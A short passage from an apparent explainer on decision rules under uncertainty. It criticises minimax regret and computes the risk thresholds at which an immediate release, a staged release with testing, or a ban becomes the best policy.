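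Minimizing the largest regret is seriously flawed because any model on the list, however implausible, can determine the choice. If someone adds a model with a 90% risk, the largest regret of a staged release rises to $1,250 billion and the ban becomes the best choice. Leaving a model off the list gives it no influence, so the analyst is still judging probabilities when she decides which models to include.

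Calculating the probabilities at which the best choice changes is often more useful. In this example, the immediate release is best if the risk is below about 0.6%, the ban is best if it is above 27.5%, and the staged release is best in between. A person who believes the risk is 1% and one who believes it is 20% can therefore support the same policy. But that range depends on how well the tests work. If they remove only 20% of the risk instead of 80%, the staged release is best only between 2.5% and about 7%, and these two people would support different policies.
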